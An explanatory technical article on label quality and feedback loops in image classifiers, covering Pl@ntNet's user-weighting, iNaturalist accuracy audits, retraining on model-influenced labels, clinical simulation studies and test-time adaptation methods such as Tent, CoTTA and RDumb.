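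These constants are design choices. Slides from a 2024 talk at the Collège de France give a new user a weight of 0.3 and a user with five species 1.2, whereas the formula gives 0.74 and 1.60. If the threshold stayed at 2, the slides' weights would require seven new users to agree, instead of three.

### Does the weighting work?

To test the algorithm, Lefort and colleagues identified 98 botanical experts among the app's users and treated their votes as correct. This gave them 26,811 test observations. They compared Pl@ntNet's algorithm with a simple majority vote and with a two-thirds rule like iNaturalist's, which requires at least two votes and gives every user the same weight. They also tried weighting users by how often they agreed with the majority.

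| Method | Agreement with experts, all test observations | Share of experts' species kept, disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Weighting by agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% |
| Two-thirds rule | 60% | 41% |
| Pl@ntNet | 99% | almost 90% |

The researchers counted an observation as an error whenever a method left it out, so the 60% for the two-thirds rule does not mean that 40% of its labels were wrong. About 36% of the test observations had only one vote, so the rule couldn't accept them. The rule suits a site where most observations get more than one vote. Across the whole dataset, which averaged 1.3 votes per observation, it kept only 23% of observations for training.

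The test also makes the other methods look more accurate than they are, because the experts' own votes counted towards the labels. When an expert was the only voter, majority vote and Pl@ntNet matched the expert automatically. The 1,263 disputed observations are therefore a better test. On these, Pl@ntNet's labels agreed with the experts more often than any other method's and kept more of their species for the next model to learn. But Pl@ntNet's formula tends to give experts high weights, so some of its advantage here probably also comes from counting the same votes it was tested against.

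### Giving the model a vote

Lefort and colleagues also tried counting the model's prediction as a vote. When they treated the model like any other user, its weight grew until its votes overrode the human users' votes, because it votes on everything and is credited with identifying a huge number of species. The next model would then have learned mostly from the previous model's predictions.

They therefore gave the model a fixed weight of 1.7. This is below 2, so the model can't validate a label alone, but it is high enough for its vote to block two users who each fall just short of that threshold. If two users with weights of 1.95 agree on a wrong species, their combined weight is 3.9. With the model voting against them, their share is 3.9/5.6, or just under 70%, and the observation becomes invalid.

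The team tested three versions of this fixed vote. The model could vote on everything, only invalidate observations, or vote only when sufficiently confident. The last version did best overall when the model voted only on predictions it gave a probability of at least 0.7.

However, the model's probabilities were unreliable. It was usually underconfident, but on disputed observations its most confident predictions were right less often than its scores indicated. Lefort and colleagues therefore advise against using the method until the probabilities are corrected. Users also see the model's suggestions before they vote. If a user accepts a suggestion without checking it and the model then votes for the same species, the algorithm counts one opinion twice.

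### Do trust scores entrench a few users?

One objection to trust scores is that they give lasting power to people who gained influence early. Pl@ntNet's formula could allow this. Once a user has identified eight species, any new species they name on their own photo automatically becomes valid unless someone objects. That label then counts as another correct identification and raises the user's weight. Because each observation gets so few votes, many of these labels may never be challenged. A user could go from eight species to 100 this way, and it would then take 12 new users to overrule them.

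The score also measures how many species a user has correctly identified, not how accurate they are. Wrong identifications don't lower it, so a user with eight correct species and hundreds of errors has the same weight as one with eight and no errors. An orchid specialist who has identified only five species has a weight of 1.60 and is outvoted on orchids by someone who has identified 100 common garden plants. A user who just agrees with the winning label on other people's photos of 80 different species gains the same weight as someone who identified eight species in their own photos.

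Weighting users' votes still makes sense because few people can recognise a rare plant, and equal votes would let several beginners overrule the one person who knew it. The formula also limits the power of prolific users, since the weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of species. Other users can still challenge any label.

The results on disputed observations suggest that weighting does more good than harm where people actually disagree. They say little about labels that one user validated and nobody else checked, which is where entrenchment would do its damage. The operator could reduce the risk by counting a species towards a user's weight only after someone else had confirmed it. Independent experts could also check a random sample of these labels. (Someone who deliberately built up a high weight in order to mislead the model would pose a different problem.)

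### Checking a random sample on iNaturalist

iNaturalist, which gives every user an equal vote, has checked random samples of its observations. In early 2024 it ran three experiments, two with 1,000 observations each and one with 10,000. Its staff invited experienced users to examine the observations and add the most precise identification they were confident of. For the second experiment, iNaturalist required these validators to have made at least three identifications of the species or group, on the same continent, that had improved an observation's label.

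About 95% of the settled, or Research Grade, observations were correct in the first experiment, 97% in the second and 95% in the third. In the second experiment, only 79% of the observations that still needed identification were correct. Training a model on Research Grade labels would therefore expose it to far fewer wrong labels than training it on every label users proposed.

Accuracy differs widely between groups of species, but the average doesn't show this because common, easily recognised species, such as mallards and monarch butterflies, make up much of the data. In the third experiment, which had more than 2,750 validators, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that only 81% of Research Grade observations of common European fungi were correct (95% confidence interval: 68% to 91%). The first two experiments together contained just five Research Grade observations of rare African insects. Three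 were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Some users doubted the validators' expertise. The staff had chosen validators by their record on the site, not by outside qualifications, and that record could include identifications of their own photos. One participant said they wouldn't normally identify most of the observations they received.

The validators could also see the existing identification and one another's answers. The experiments on deference suggest that this inflated the measured accuracy, because people who see a wrong label often accept it. iNaturalist saw no reason to expect validators' mistakes to inflate the accuracy, and argued that they were rare because validators disagreed on fewer than 2% of observations. But validators who can see each other's answers will disagree less than they would independently. iNaturalist also counted observations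 as not correct when nobody could settle them, which lowered the Research Grade figure by up to three points in the first two experiments. A blind test, in which validators see only the photo, date and place, would show how much deference had raised the figure.

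## What happens when the model is retrained on labels it influenced?

When users accept a classifier's wrong suggestions and the operator retrains it on those labels, the retraining can reinforce the classifier's errors. How much it does so depends mainly on what the classifier does when its confidence is low and on how many labels still come from people who judged the images independently.

Suppose a classifier can't tell apart 300 photos of hospital staff, of which people have labelled 200 "nurse" and 100 "doctor". It then labels 100 similar photos, all as "nurse", because that guess is right two times out of three. If the operator adds these labels to the training data, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 75%. After the next 100 photos it is 80%, and it keeps climbing towards 100%, even though a third of the people in the new photos are doctors.

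The classifier could instead pick labels at random in the proportions it has learned, giving "nurse" to about 67 of the 100 new photos and "doctor" to about 33. The share of "nurse" labels then stays near 67%, but fewer photos are labeled correctly. Always choosing the more likely label is right 67% of the time, while picking at random is right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). The method that is more accurate for current users therefore leaves a more distorted dataset for training the next version.

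### How far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, start from an example like this one and work out how much the bias can grow if people go on labelling some of the pictures themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. People label an initial set of *n*<sub>0</sub> pictures, and the operator trains the first version on them.
2. New pictures arrive. People label *m* of them, and the current version labels another *k*, which nobody corrects.
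3. The operator adds all the new pictures to the old ones and trains a new version from scratch.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The new pictures always come from the same mix, and people always label them the same way, so any growth in bias comes from the updates rather than from data drift.

To measure bias, the operator chooses something to average over the pictures, such as the share labelled "nurse". Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be that share when people do the labelling, and *B<sub>t</sub>* the share in the answers of the version trained after *t* rounds. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, on average over repeated runs,

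$$|B_t-B_0|\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Here *δ* is the most bias that a single training run can add. It is the largest gap, across all possible labellings of the same pictures, between the share in the training labels and the average share in the trained model's answers. The 2023 paper calls this the uniform faithfulness error, and the 2022 preprint of *Data Feedback Loops* calls it calibration error.

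Suppose that in each round people label 1,000 pictures and the model labels 4,000, and that *δ* is 2 percentage points. The factor is 5,000/1,000, or 5, so the model's answers can be at most 10 points off. If people labelled half of the new pictures, the limit would be 4 points, and if they labelled none, there would be no limit.

The factor is easiest to understand if each version trains only on the newest batch. The first model is 2 points too high. It labels 80% of the next batch, so that batch is 1.6 points too high. Training adds another 2 points, which makes the second model 3.6 points too high, and the third 4.88. Each increase is a fifth smaller than the last, and the error approaches 10 points. Keeping the old data makes the error grow much more slowly. With 50,000 human labels at the start, the error can reach only about 4.9 points after 90 rounds, according to a more detailed version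 of the formula.

The proof assumes that *δ* does not grow as the dataset grows. An operator can't measure *δ* directly, because it covers every possible way of labelling the pictures. Taori and Hashimoto estimated it from the bias of the first model. That estimate may be too low, so the limits they plot for their experiments are not guaranteed to hold.

The bound is useless for the hospital photos. A classifier that always answers "nurse" gives that answer 33 points too often from the start, and the bound allows an error of 67 points even if people label half of the new pictures. Fresh human labels still protect the dataset, where the share of "nurse" would settle at 83% instead of approaching 100%, but the classifier's best guess for such a photo remains "nurse" throughout.

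Real image classifiers also give their best guess, yet many behave more like the random labeller. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture that if a network fits its training labels perfectly, its answers on pictures it can't tell apart will have roughly the same proportions as the labels it learned from. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar stored photo shows how this can happen. Two thirds of the stored photos are labelled "nurse", so about two thirds of the new ones get that label, although nothing in the procedure is random.

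### Two experiments with pictures

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the loop on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small synthetic pictures with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They set the proportion of dog pictures to half. They started with 50,000 labelled pictures, added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds, and retrained the network from scratch every time.

The share of pictures the model classified as dogs grew by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set had become ten times larger. The small change in bias in the 80% test is surprising, because by the end earlier versions of the model had supplied 360,000 of the 500,000 training labels.

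Bias grew less when the majority class was ships instead of dogs. With shorter training, the networks were less accurate and more biased, which is consistent with the idea that a network must fit its training labels closely to reproduce their proportions. A check on real photos from the CINIC-10 dataset covered far fewer rounds.

The second experiment, which went worse, used imSitu, a dataset of photos of activities such as cooking, with labels for the activity and for the people and things involved. Zhao and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network trained on imSitu exaggerates gender differences. Of the cooking photos, 67% had the label "female", but the network gave that label to 84%.

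Taori and Hashimoto selected activities for which between 60% and 80% of the human labels were "female", averaging 70%. The first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photos, and to 95% when it labelled half. For activities that mostly showed men, the bias grew in the other direction. People had labelled 31% of those photos "female", but the model ended up giving that label to less than 10%.

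The final model was 27 points too high, but the loop added only 7 of those points. Training on human labels had produced the other 20 before the model labelled anything. An operator who noticed the problem after 16 rounds and stopped using the model's labels would still have a very biased classifier. The estimated bound correctly indicated a risk, but only roughly. Five times 20 points is 100, so the bound did not rule out a model that answered "female" every time.

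Taori and Hashimoto compared best guesses with random sampling on text but not on pictures. They repeatedly retrained a small language model, GPT-2, on data that included its own sentence endings. When the model searched for the most likely ending, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it sampled endings at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The increase with search also exceeded the estimated bound. They attribute this to the search method, which does not meet the conditions of the proof.

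### When a false alarm becomes the record

In a hospital, a model's prediction can change the patient's outcome as well as the recorded label. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model trains on that record.

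Two studies from the University of Toronto simulated this loop. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied how it develops, and Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked at what makes it faster or slower. Both used records of about 31,000 stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital, from 1996 to 2019. The inputs were tables of numbers such as heart rate and blood test results, and the 2022 study added data on income and credit risk. Neither study used images, and nobody observed real doctors following the model. The researchers changed the labels themselves, by this rule:

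$$\hat y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=1\\1 & \text{with probability } p\text{, if } y=0 \text{ and the model predicted } 1\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y* is the original outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, and *ŷ* is the label that the next version learns from. *p* is the chance that a patient who would have survived dies after the model predicts death. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the label stays the same, because the patient would die even with treatment.

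Most of the experiments set *p* to 1, a deliberate worst case in which the model decides alone and every false alarm becomes a death. For a photo app, *p* would be the chance that a user accepts a wrong tag. That chance can also be high, since people in the bird experiment accepted up to 78% of the wrong labels they saw.

The table shows why the records stop being a useful test. In its example, 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal treatment. The model flags 70 of them, and 180 of the 900 who would survive.

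| | Original outcomes | Recorded, *p* = 0.5 | Recorded, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 190 | 280 |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 28% | 64% | 100% |
| Share of deaths the model had flagged | 70% | 84% | 89% |

The model seems to have improved by both of the usual measures. Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a jump in the last row after launch, because it may be a sign of a feedback loop.

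The hospital case differs from a photo library because the false alarm changes the outcome itself, and the recorded death is real. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses the term "performative drift" for changes like this that a model causes in the data it later has to predict. A fox that an app calls a dog is still a fox, so an expert can look at the photo again and recover the right label, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have lived without the false alarm.

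### Why AUC can hide the problem

In one test in their 2020 study, Adam and colleagues updated a simple model, a logistic regression, 50 times. They set the alarm threshold to flag 20% of survivors and reset it after every update to keep to that target. The false alarm rate on separate, uncorrupted test data still kept rising, but the AUC (called AUROC in the ultrasound study), which depends only on how the model ranks patients, stayed flat.

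A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose 900 patients in a group would survive with normal treatment, and the model flags the 180 with the highest scores. If all 180 die, the records show only 720 survivors. To flag 20% of those, the operator has to lower the threshold enough to catch another 144. In the next group, the model flags 324 of the 900 patients who would survive, or 36%. One more round raises this to 49%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so AUC has not changed, and the operator believes the rate is still 20%.

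The loop was even stronger when the researchers left the threshold unchanged. The damage does sometimes show up in AUC. When they retrained a random forest each year with the loop present, its AUC fell below that of a model they had never updated. Without the loop, the updated model did better than both, so whether updating helped depended on whether the new labels were sound.

### Old data slow the loop down

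The 2020 study also compared several ways of updating. It found online updates more vulnerable than refitting on all the data, but the full results suggest that keeping the old data in the training set matters most.

| Update | How fast false alarms grew |
|---|---|
| One gradient step on the latest batch | Fastest |
| Full refit on the past year only | Among the fastest |
| One gradient step on everything since launch, without the original training data | Fast at first, then close to a full refit on all data |
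| One gradient step on all data, including the original training data | Among the slowest |
| Full refit on all data | Among the slowest |

A full refit did badly if it used only the past year's data, while single gradient steps did well if they included the original training data, whose labels the model had not influenced. But earlier work on the same hospital's records had found that refitting on the past year's data was the best way to handle real changes in the data. An operator who discards old images to keep up with such changes therefore also loses the labels that limit the feedback loop.

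The 2022 study found the same pattern when it varied how often the model was updated. Frequent small updates did no more harm than rare large ones if the researchers kept all the data, but they did clearly more harm if only a window of recent data was kept, once the last original examples had dropped out of it.

### Thresholds, doubt and the size of the model

A model that raises fewer false alarms corrupts fewer labels. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best F1 score (a combined measure of how many alarms are right and how many deaths the model catches) flagged 19% of survivors. Adam and colleagues recommend first setting the lowest clinically acceptable F1 score, then choosing the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. The threshold chosen this way flagged 9% of survivors, and from about 2002 onwards the model that used it ranked patients better on average.

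Users' doubt limits the deterioration even more than a cautious threshold does. The researchers compared two models, one that flagged 20% of survivors, where half of the false alarms came true, and one that flagged 10%, where all of them did. Both corrupted about as many labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. Their explanation is that a higher threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas users who reject half of the false alarms at random also catch some that the model was confident about.

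The 2020 study had already found that false alarms grew more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model only 50 to 90% of the time. In another test, the doctors' trust fell as the model's false alarm rate on the clean original data rose. This drop in trust helped with one kind of model but not with a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose, which kept its false alarm rate on the original data low, so the doctors still trusted it.

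When the initial false alarm rate was 10%, the researchers saw no clear difference between networks with zero to four hidden layers. At 20%, the deepest network deteriorated fastest and the simplest model slowest, although the deepest performed best when there was enough data and no feedback loop. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to stop a network from memorising its training data, substantially reduced the damage.

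This seems to contradict Taori and Hashimoto, who found that networks that fit their training labels closely were more stable, but the two groups measured different things. A network that memorises its labels reproduces their proportions, which is good if those are about right, but also their errors, and in the hospital simulation every wrong label erred in the same direction. Modern image classifiers are far larger than the networks in the Toronto studies, so they can memorise systematic errors, but nobody has shown that they would deteriorate at the same rate.

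Finding the corrupted labels afterwards is hard. The 2022 study tried three methods, including one that retrains the model without a given example to see whether the model improves. On the credit data, none did better than chance. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to discard every new example that the model had predicted as positive. In a photo app, this would mean discarding all the "fox" tags that users accepted, many of them correct, and learning only from the foxes that the classifier missed. The benefit may also be largely unrelated to the loop, because the 2020 study found that dropping these examples raised AUC even without a loop.

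### When retraining settles down

Researchers have studied loops like these since 2020 under the name "performative prediction", which covers any prediction that changes the data it will later have to predict. The main result is that if the model's influence is small enough, repeated retraining settles on a version that no longer changes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple formula for the process:

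$$f_{t+1}=\alpha f^{*}+\beta f_t$$

Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the current model's prediction, and *f*\* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. *α* and *β* measure how strongly the signal and the prediction affect the next labels.

Suppose the true share of "female" labels for an activity is 70%, but the first model predicts 90%. If 20% of the new labels follow the truth and 80% follow the model, then *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.8. The second model predicts 86%, the third predicts 82.8%, and the predictions slowly return to 70%, so retraining gradually corrects the original mistake in this example.

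On imSitu, the same proportions made a similar mistake worse because the model added bias of its own each time it was trained, whereas Hardt's model reproduces the average of its training labels exactly. In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, *δ* is large for the imSitu model and zero for Hardt's. To predict whether a loop will do harm, an operator therefore needs to know whether training exaggerates bias in the labels, as well as what share of the labels comes from the model.

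Retraining can also settle on a wrong prediction. Hardt's example is a video site that displays a video more prominently when its model predicts a longer viewing time. If viewers would watch a video for 4 minutes on its own merits and *β* is 0.6, the prediction settles at 10 minutes (4 divided by 1 − 0.6). If *β* is 1 or more, the prediction grows without limit. Hardt shows that the operator can prevent this growth with a large enough penalty on high predictions, and that the predictions are then proportional to how long people would watch each video on its own merits. The model ranks the videos correctly but may get the number of minutes wrong, much as the hospital model kept its ranking while its alarms increased.

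*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the training sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. If an app's existing users have got used to accepting its suggestions, the app may look accurate to its operator but do badly with people who have just installed it.

The best-known loop of this kind is model collapse, in which a generative model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer kinds of data or degenerates in other ways. A classifier is safer in one respect because it labels real photos rather than replacing them, so foxes still appear in the photos even if the label "fox" becomes rare. The remedy is similar, though. Hardt cites studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised generative models, just as old labels slowed the loop in the hospital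 simulation.

Operators should check for bias before they see a general decline. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies, differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of collapse, even while the models became better at predicting text. In the small-scale CIFAR experiment, accuracy and bias also rose together.

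Training on a model's own labels can also be useful. If people make random mistakes, a model can learn the pattern behind their labels, and its predictions may then be more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) reviews several methods that rely on this. One of them keeps only the examples where the model's prediction matches the given label. This works against random mistakes, but it has the same weakness as trust scores that reward users for matching the classifier. If the model systematically labels female doctors as nurses, the filter removes the labels that could have corrected it.

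### Which human labels hold the loop back

In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, *m* counts only labels that people gave independently of the model. A suggestion that a user accepted without checking belongs in *k*, even if the database records it as a human label. Suppose an operator believes that people and the model each labeled 1,000 of the new pictures, which gives a factor of 2. If 600 of the human labels were unchecked suggestions, the true numbers are 400 and 1,600, and the factor is 5.

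The number of independent labels also has to grow with the app, or their share will fall. If an operator pays experts to label 1,000 pictures a month, the factor is 2 when the model labels another 1,000, but 11 when it labels 10,000. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the share stays constant, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their work.

The independent labels should also cover the same kinds of picture as the model's labels. If experts label only the pictures that users complain about, they may never correct the errors that users accept. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a classification of feedback loops that includes those in which the model affects which examples enter the dataset. For example, people may stop uploading photos of insects that an app never recognises. The formula does not cover that case, because it assumes the mix of pictures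 stays the same.

Labels that target a specific error correct it better than general labels do, but the operator must already know about the error. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a small mark in the corner of every car picture, so that it learned to treat the mark as a sign of a car. Adding the mark to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its answers. Further training, partly on correctly labelled pictures of other things with the mark, reduced this to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the mark reduced it only to about 25%.

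Even many independent labels may not keep bias from growing. On imSitu, the bias grew by 5 points even though half of the new photos in every round had correct labels from people.

### What newer studies and real products show

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have replicated Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments or published a measurement of such a feedback loop in a photo-tagging or species-identification app. The closest new evidence is two other tests by Zhang and colleagues, which had very different results.

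Both tests began with a network that had trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels for 30 passes through the data. In the first test, the program changed the label of a car picture half of the time. It used the network's answer if that was wrong, and the network's most likely wrong answer otherwise. Average accuracy on cars ended up between 23% and 50%, depending on how long this went on, and results varied greatly between runs. The program deliberately marked correct answers as wrong, which no real app does.

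In the second test, after every pass, the program picked the 7.5% of training pictures the network was least sure about and replaced their labels with the network's best guesses. This is much closer to an app that fills in missing labels itself. After 50 passes, the program had relabelled about 70% of the pictures, but accuracy on cars was still 92%, roughly the same as at the start, so most of the network's guesses must have been right. A similar test on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset gave lower and more variable scores, but it had only 50 test pictures for the class in question, too few to draw firm conclusions.

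*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied a related loop with image classifiers. That loop passed generated pictures from one generation to the next instead of the classifier's own labels, so the study does not test Taori and Hashimoto's result.

Real measurements are scarce for practical reasons. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an operator sees only the data that arose under the model in use, not what would have happened without it. The effects may also take years to appear. In the forum thread *"Helping" the computer vision*, an iNaturalist developer said that the team often changed how it exported the training data, which made many past models hard to compare, and that extra experiments cost too much. A skewed dataset doesn't prove there is a loop either, since the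 skew may predate the model.

The usual accuracy test may miss a feedback loop completely. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* compared the model's answers with the community's on 1,000 observations from each of several groups of species, counting the model as right when the two agreed. The model had not trained on these observations, which is good practice. But if users had accepted an earlier version's wrong suggestion for one of them, the new version would be counted as right for repeating it.

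*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) looked for this kind of distortion in medical images. The researchers asked 51 secondary school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a classifier. The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels of the public collection used to train it. The researchers then had the X-rays graded independently by a radiologist and two trainees, who considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

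This is only weak evidence that the first result was inflated. The second test had about half as many pictures, and the estimated effect of the help was not much smaller (an odds ratio of 1.16 against 1.23). The three graders also disagreed a lot before they discussed the cases. But the study shows that the apparent benefit of a classifier can depend on who supplied the correct answers.

There are a few signs of feedback loops in real products outside image classification. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik that found that the property site Zillow's price estimates amplified errors in house prices. According to Taori and Hashimoto's preprint, Google researchers worried that their translation system would learn from its own translations online, and began marking its output so they could recognise it.

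An operator could measure the effect of the labels by training two models that differ only in where their labels came from. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes doing this with AI-made labels and clinicians' labels, using the same cases, number of labels and computing power for both models. It found no such comparison on new patients among the studies it reviewed. It also recommends recording the source of every label and having people audit a random sample that includes the AI's labels. A photo app could run a similar comparison by hiding its suggestions from a random group of users, then training one model on their labels and another on the same number of labels from everyone else.

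## Can a classifier safely adapt to new images without labels?

A classifier in use can also adapt to new pictures without human labels, using only the pictures and its own predictions. This is called test-time adaptation, and it can raise accuracy considerably when fog or a dirty lens changes the pictures. But many methods eventually leave the classifier worse than if it had not adapted, and short tests don't reveal this.

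Test-time adaptation is meant to handle changes in the images, not changes in which label is correct. If ornithologists split a species in two, the model can't learn the new names from unlabelled photos.

### Training a model to be more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that many later ones build on. It trains the model to lower its entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is:

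$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability the model gives class *c*. Suppose it gives a foggy photo 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "fox". The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the entropy falls by the same amount whether the photo shows a dog or a fox.

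With two classes, each step raises the probability of whichever class already has the higher probability. The gradient is about twice as large when that probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.6, so a fairly confident mistake changes the model more than a less confident one. The method can still work because, on average, confident predictions are right more often.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network so that they centre on zero. It works in batches:

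1. For each batch of new pictures (64 in the ImageNet tests), Tent recalculates the average and spread that these layers use, replacing the figures from training.
2. The model labels the pictures.
3. Tent takes one gradient step to lower the average entropy. The step changes only a scale and a shift for each set of values in these layers, which together make up less than 1% of the model's weights.
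4. The changed model handles the next batch.

The first step matters because the averages and spreads from training may not fit the new images. Suppose a value averaged 10 in training, with a spread of 2, but fog lowers the average to 4 and the spread to 1. A reading of 5 is now above average, but with the old figures the layer computes (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, which is far below average. With the new figures, it computes (5 − 4)/1 = 1.

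Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog. At the highest severity, the unchanged model was 59.2% accurate. Recalculating the averages and spreads raised accuracy to 82.7%, and lowering the entropy added only 3 more percentage points.

Tent can also fail quickly. A model trained on handwritten digits was 28.7% accurate on photos of house numbers, and Tent lowered this to 20.2%. Most of the model's guesses were already wrong, so making it more confident mostly reinforced errors.

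### A slowly averaged teacher

Tent was originally tested on each kind of image damage separately, but pictures from a camera in use may show one kind after another. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tested Tent on all 15 kinds in sequence without resetting the model. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Tent's accuracy fell from 62.8% on the first kind of damage to 9.6% on the last, where the unchanged model was 58.8% accurate.

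Their own method, CoTTA, uses two copies of the network, called the teacher and the student:

1. The teacher predicts a label for each new picture. If the original model was unsure about the picture, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of it.
2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's prediction.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
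4. CoTTA resets a random 1% of the student's weights to their original values.

The third step uses a running average, where *θ′* stands for the teacher's weights and *θ* for the student's:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta$$

With *α* = 0.999, a common setting, a single bad batch hardly affects the teacher. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA averaged 83.8% accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage, compared with 79.3% for Tent and 56.5% for the unchanged model.

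However, the original weights' direct share in the teacher shrinks with every step, to 37% after 1,000 batches and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, which were trained on the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones. Averaging therefore delays the feedback loop but doesn't break it, as *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) also argues.

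### How a model collapses

A model that labels every photo "dog" with complete certainty is useless, but it gets the best possible score under entropy minimisation because its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value.

Researchers call this failure "collapse", but define it in two ways. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) defines it as a model ceasing to predict some classes that still appear in the pictures. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the model's accuracy falling below that of the unchanged model.

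Hoang and colleagues simulated the process with two groups of numbers, centred on 0 and 2. A simple classifier assigned each new number to a group and updated that group's average. When the researchers moved 10% of the correctly labelled members of the second group into the first, the first group's average rose. The classifier then assigned more members of the second group to the first, which raised the average further. Eventually it put every number in the first group. Without the deliberate errors, the classifier remained accurate.

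In a real network, the classes that merged tended to have embeddings that were already close together. After many rounds of adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, one model labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane".

### What happens on long streams

Press and colleagues built a much longer test, with 7.5 million pictures per run. Two kinds of damage overlap and are gradually replaced by others, while the overall difficulty stays about the same. The table shows average accuracy at medium difficulty for ResNet-50, a standard network.

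| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 17.3% |
| Recalculating averages and spreads only | 27.9% |
| Tent | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% |
| ETA (ignores unsure and repetitive predictions) | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights) | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 38.9% |

On an earlier test with 750,000 pictures, ETA had scored 43.8% and seemed stable. An operator who relied on that test would have released a method that does worse than no adaptation.

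RDumb restores all the original weights after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 pictures. This works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 batches, and deteriorates slowly. In a separate test, resetting every 125 batches gave 42.1% accuracy, every 1,000 gave 46.7% and every 2,000 gave 46.4%, so the interval mattered little as long as it wasn't too short.

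Hoang and colleagues tested models in a setting more like that of a fixed camera, which records the same conditions again and again. In the CIFAR-10-C test, they ran the models through the same 15 kinds of image damage 20 times, for a total of 3 million pictures. Pictures of the same class also tended to arrive together.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first pass | CIFAR-10-C, 20th pass | ImageNet-C, first pass | ImageNet-C, 20th pass |
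|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| RoTTA | 75.4% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 0.4% |
| PeTTA | 75.7% | 77.0% | 34.7% | 39.8% |

RoTTA, an earlier teacher-student method, was designed for streams like this. It did well at first, but on CIFAR-10-C it performed worse than the unchanged model on the seventh pass.

Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, measures how far each class's average embedding has moved from its original position. As that distance grows, PeTTA slows the teacher's updates and pulls the student more strongly towards the original weights. It also penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. PeTTA needs a small sample of pictures like those in the original training data to measure the distance.

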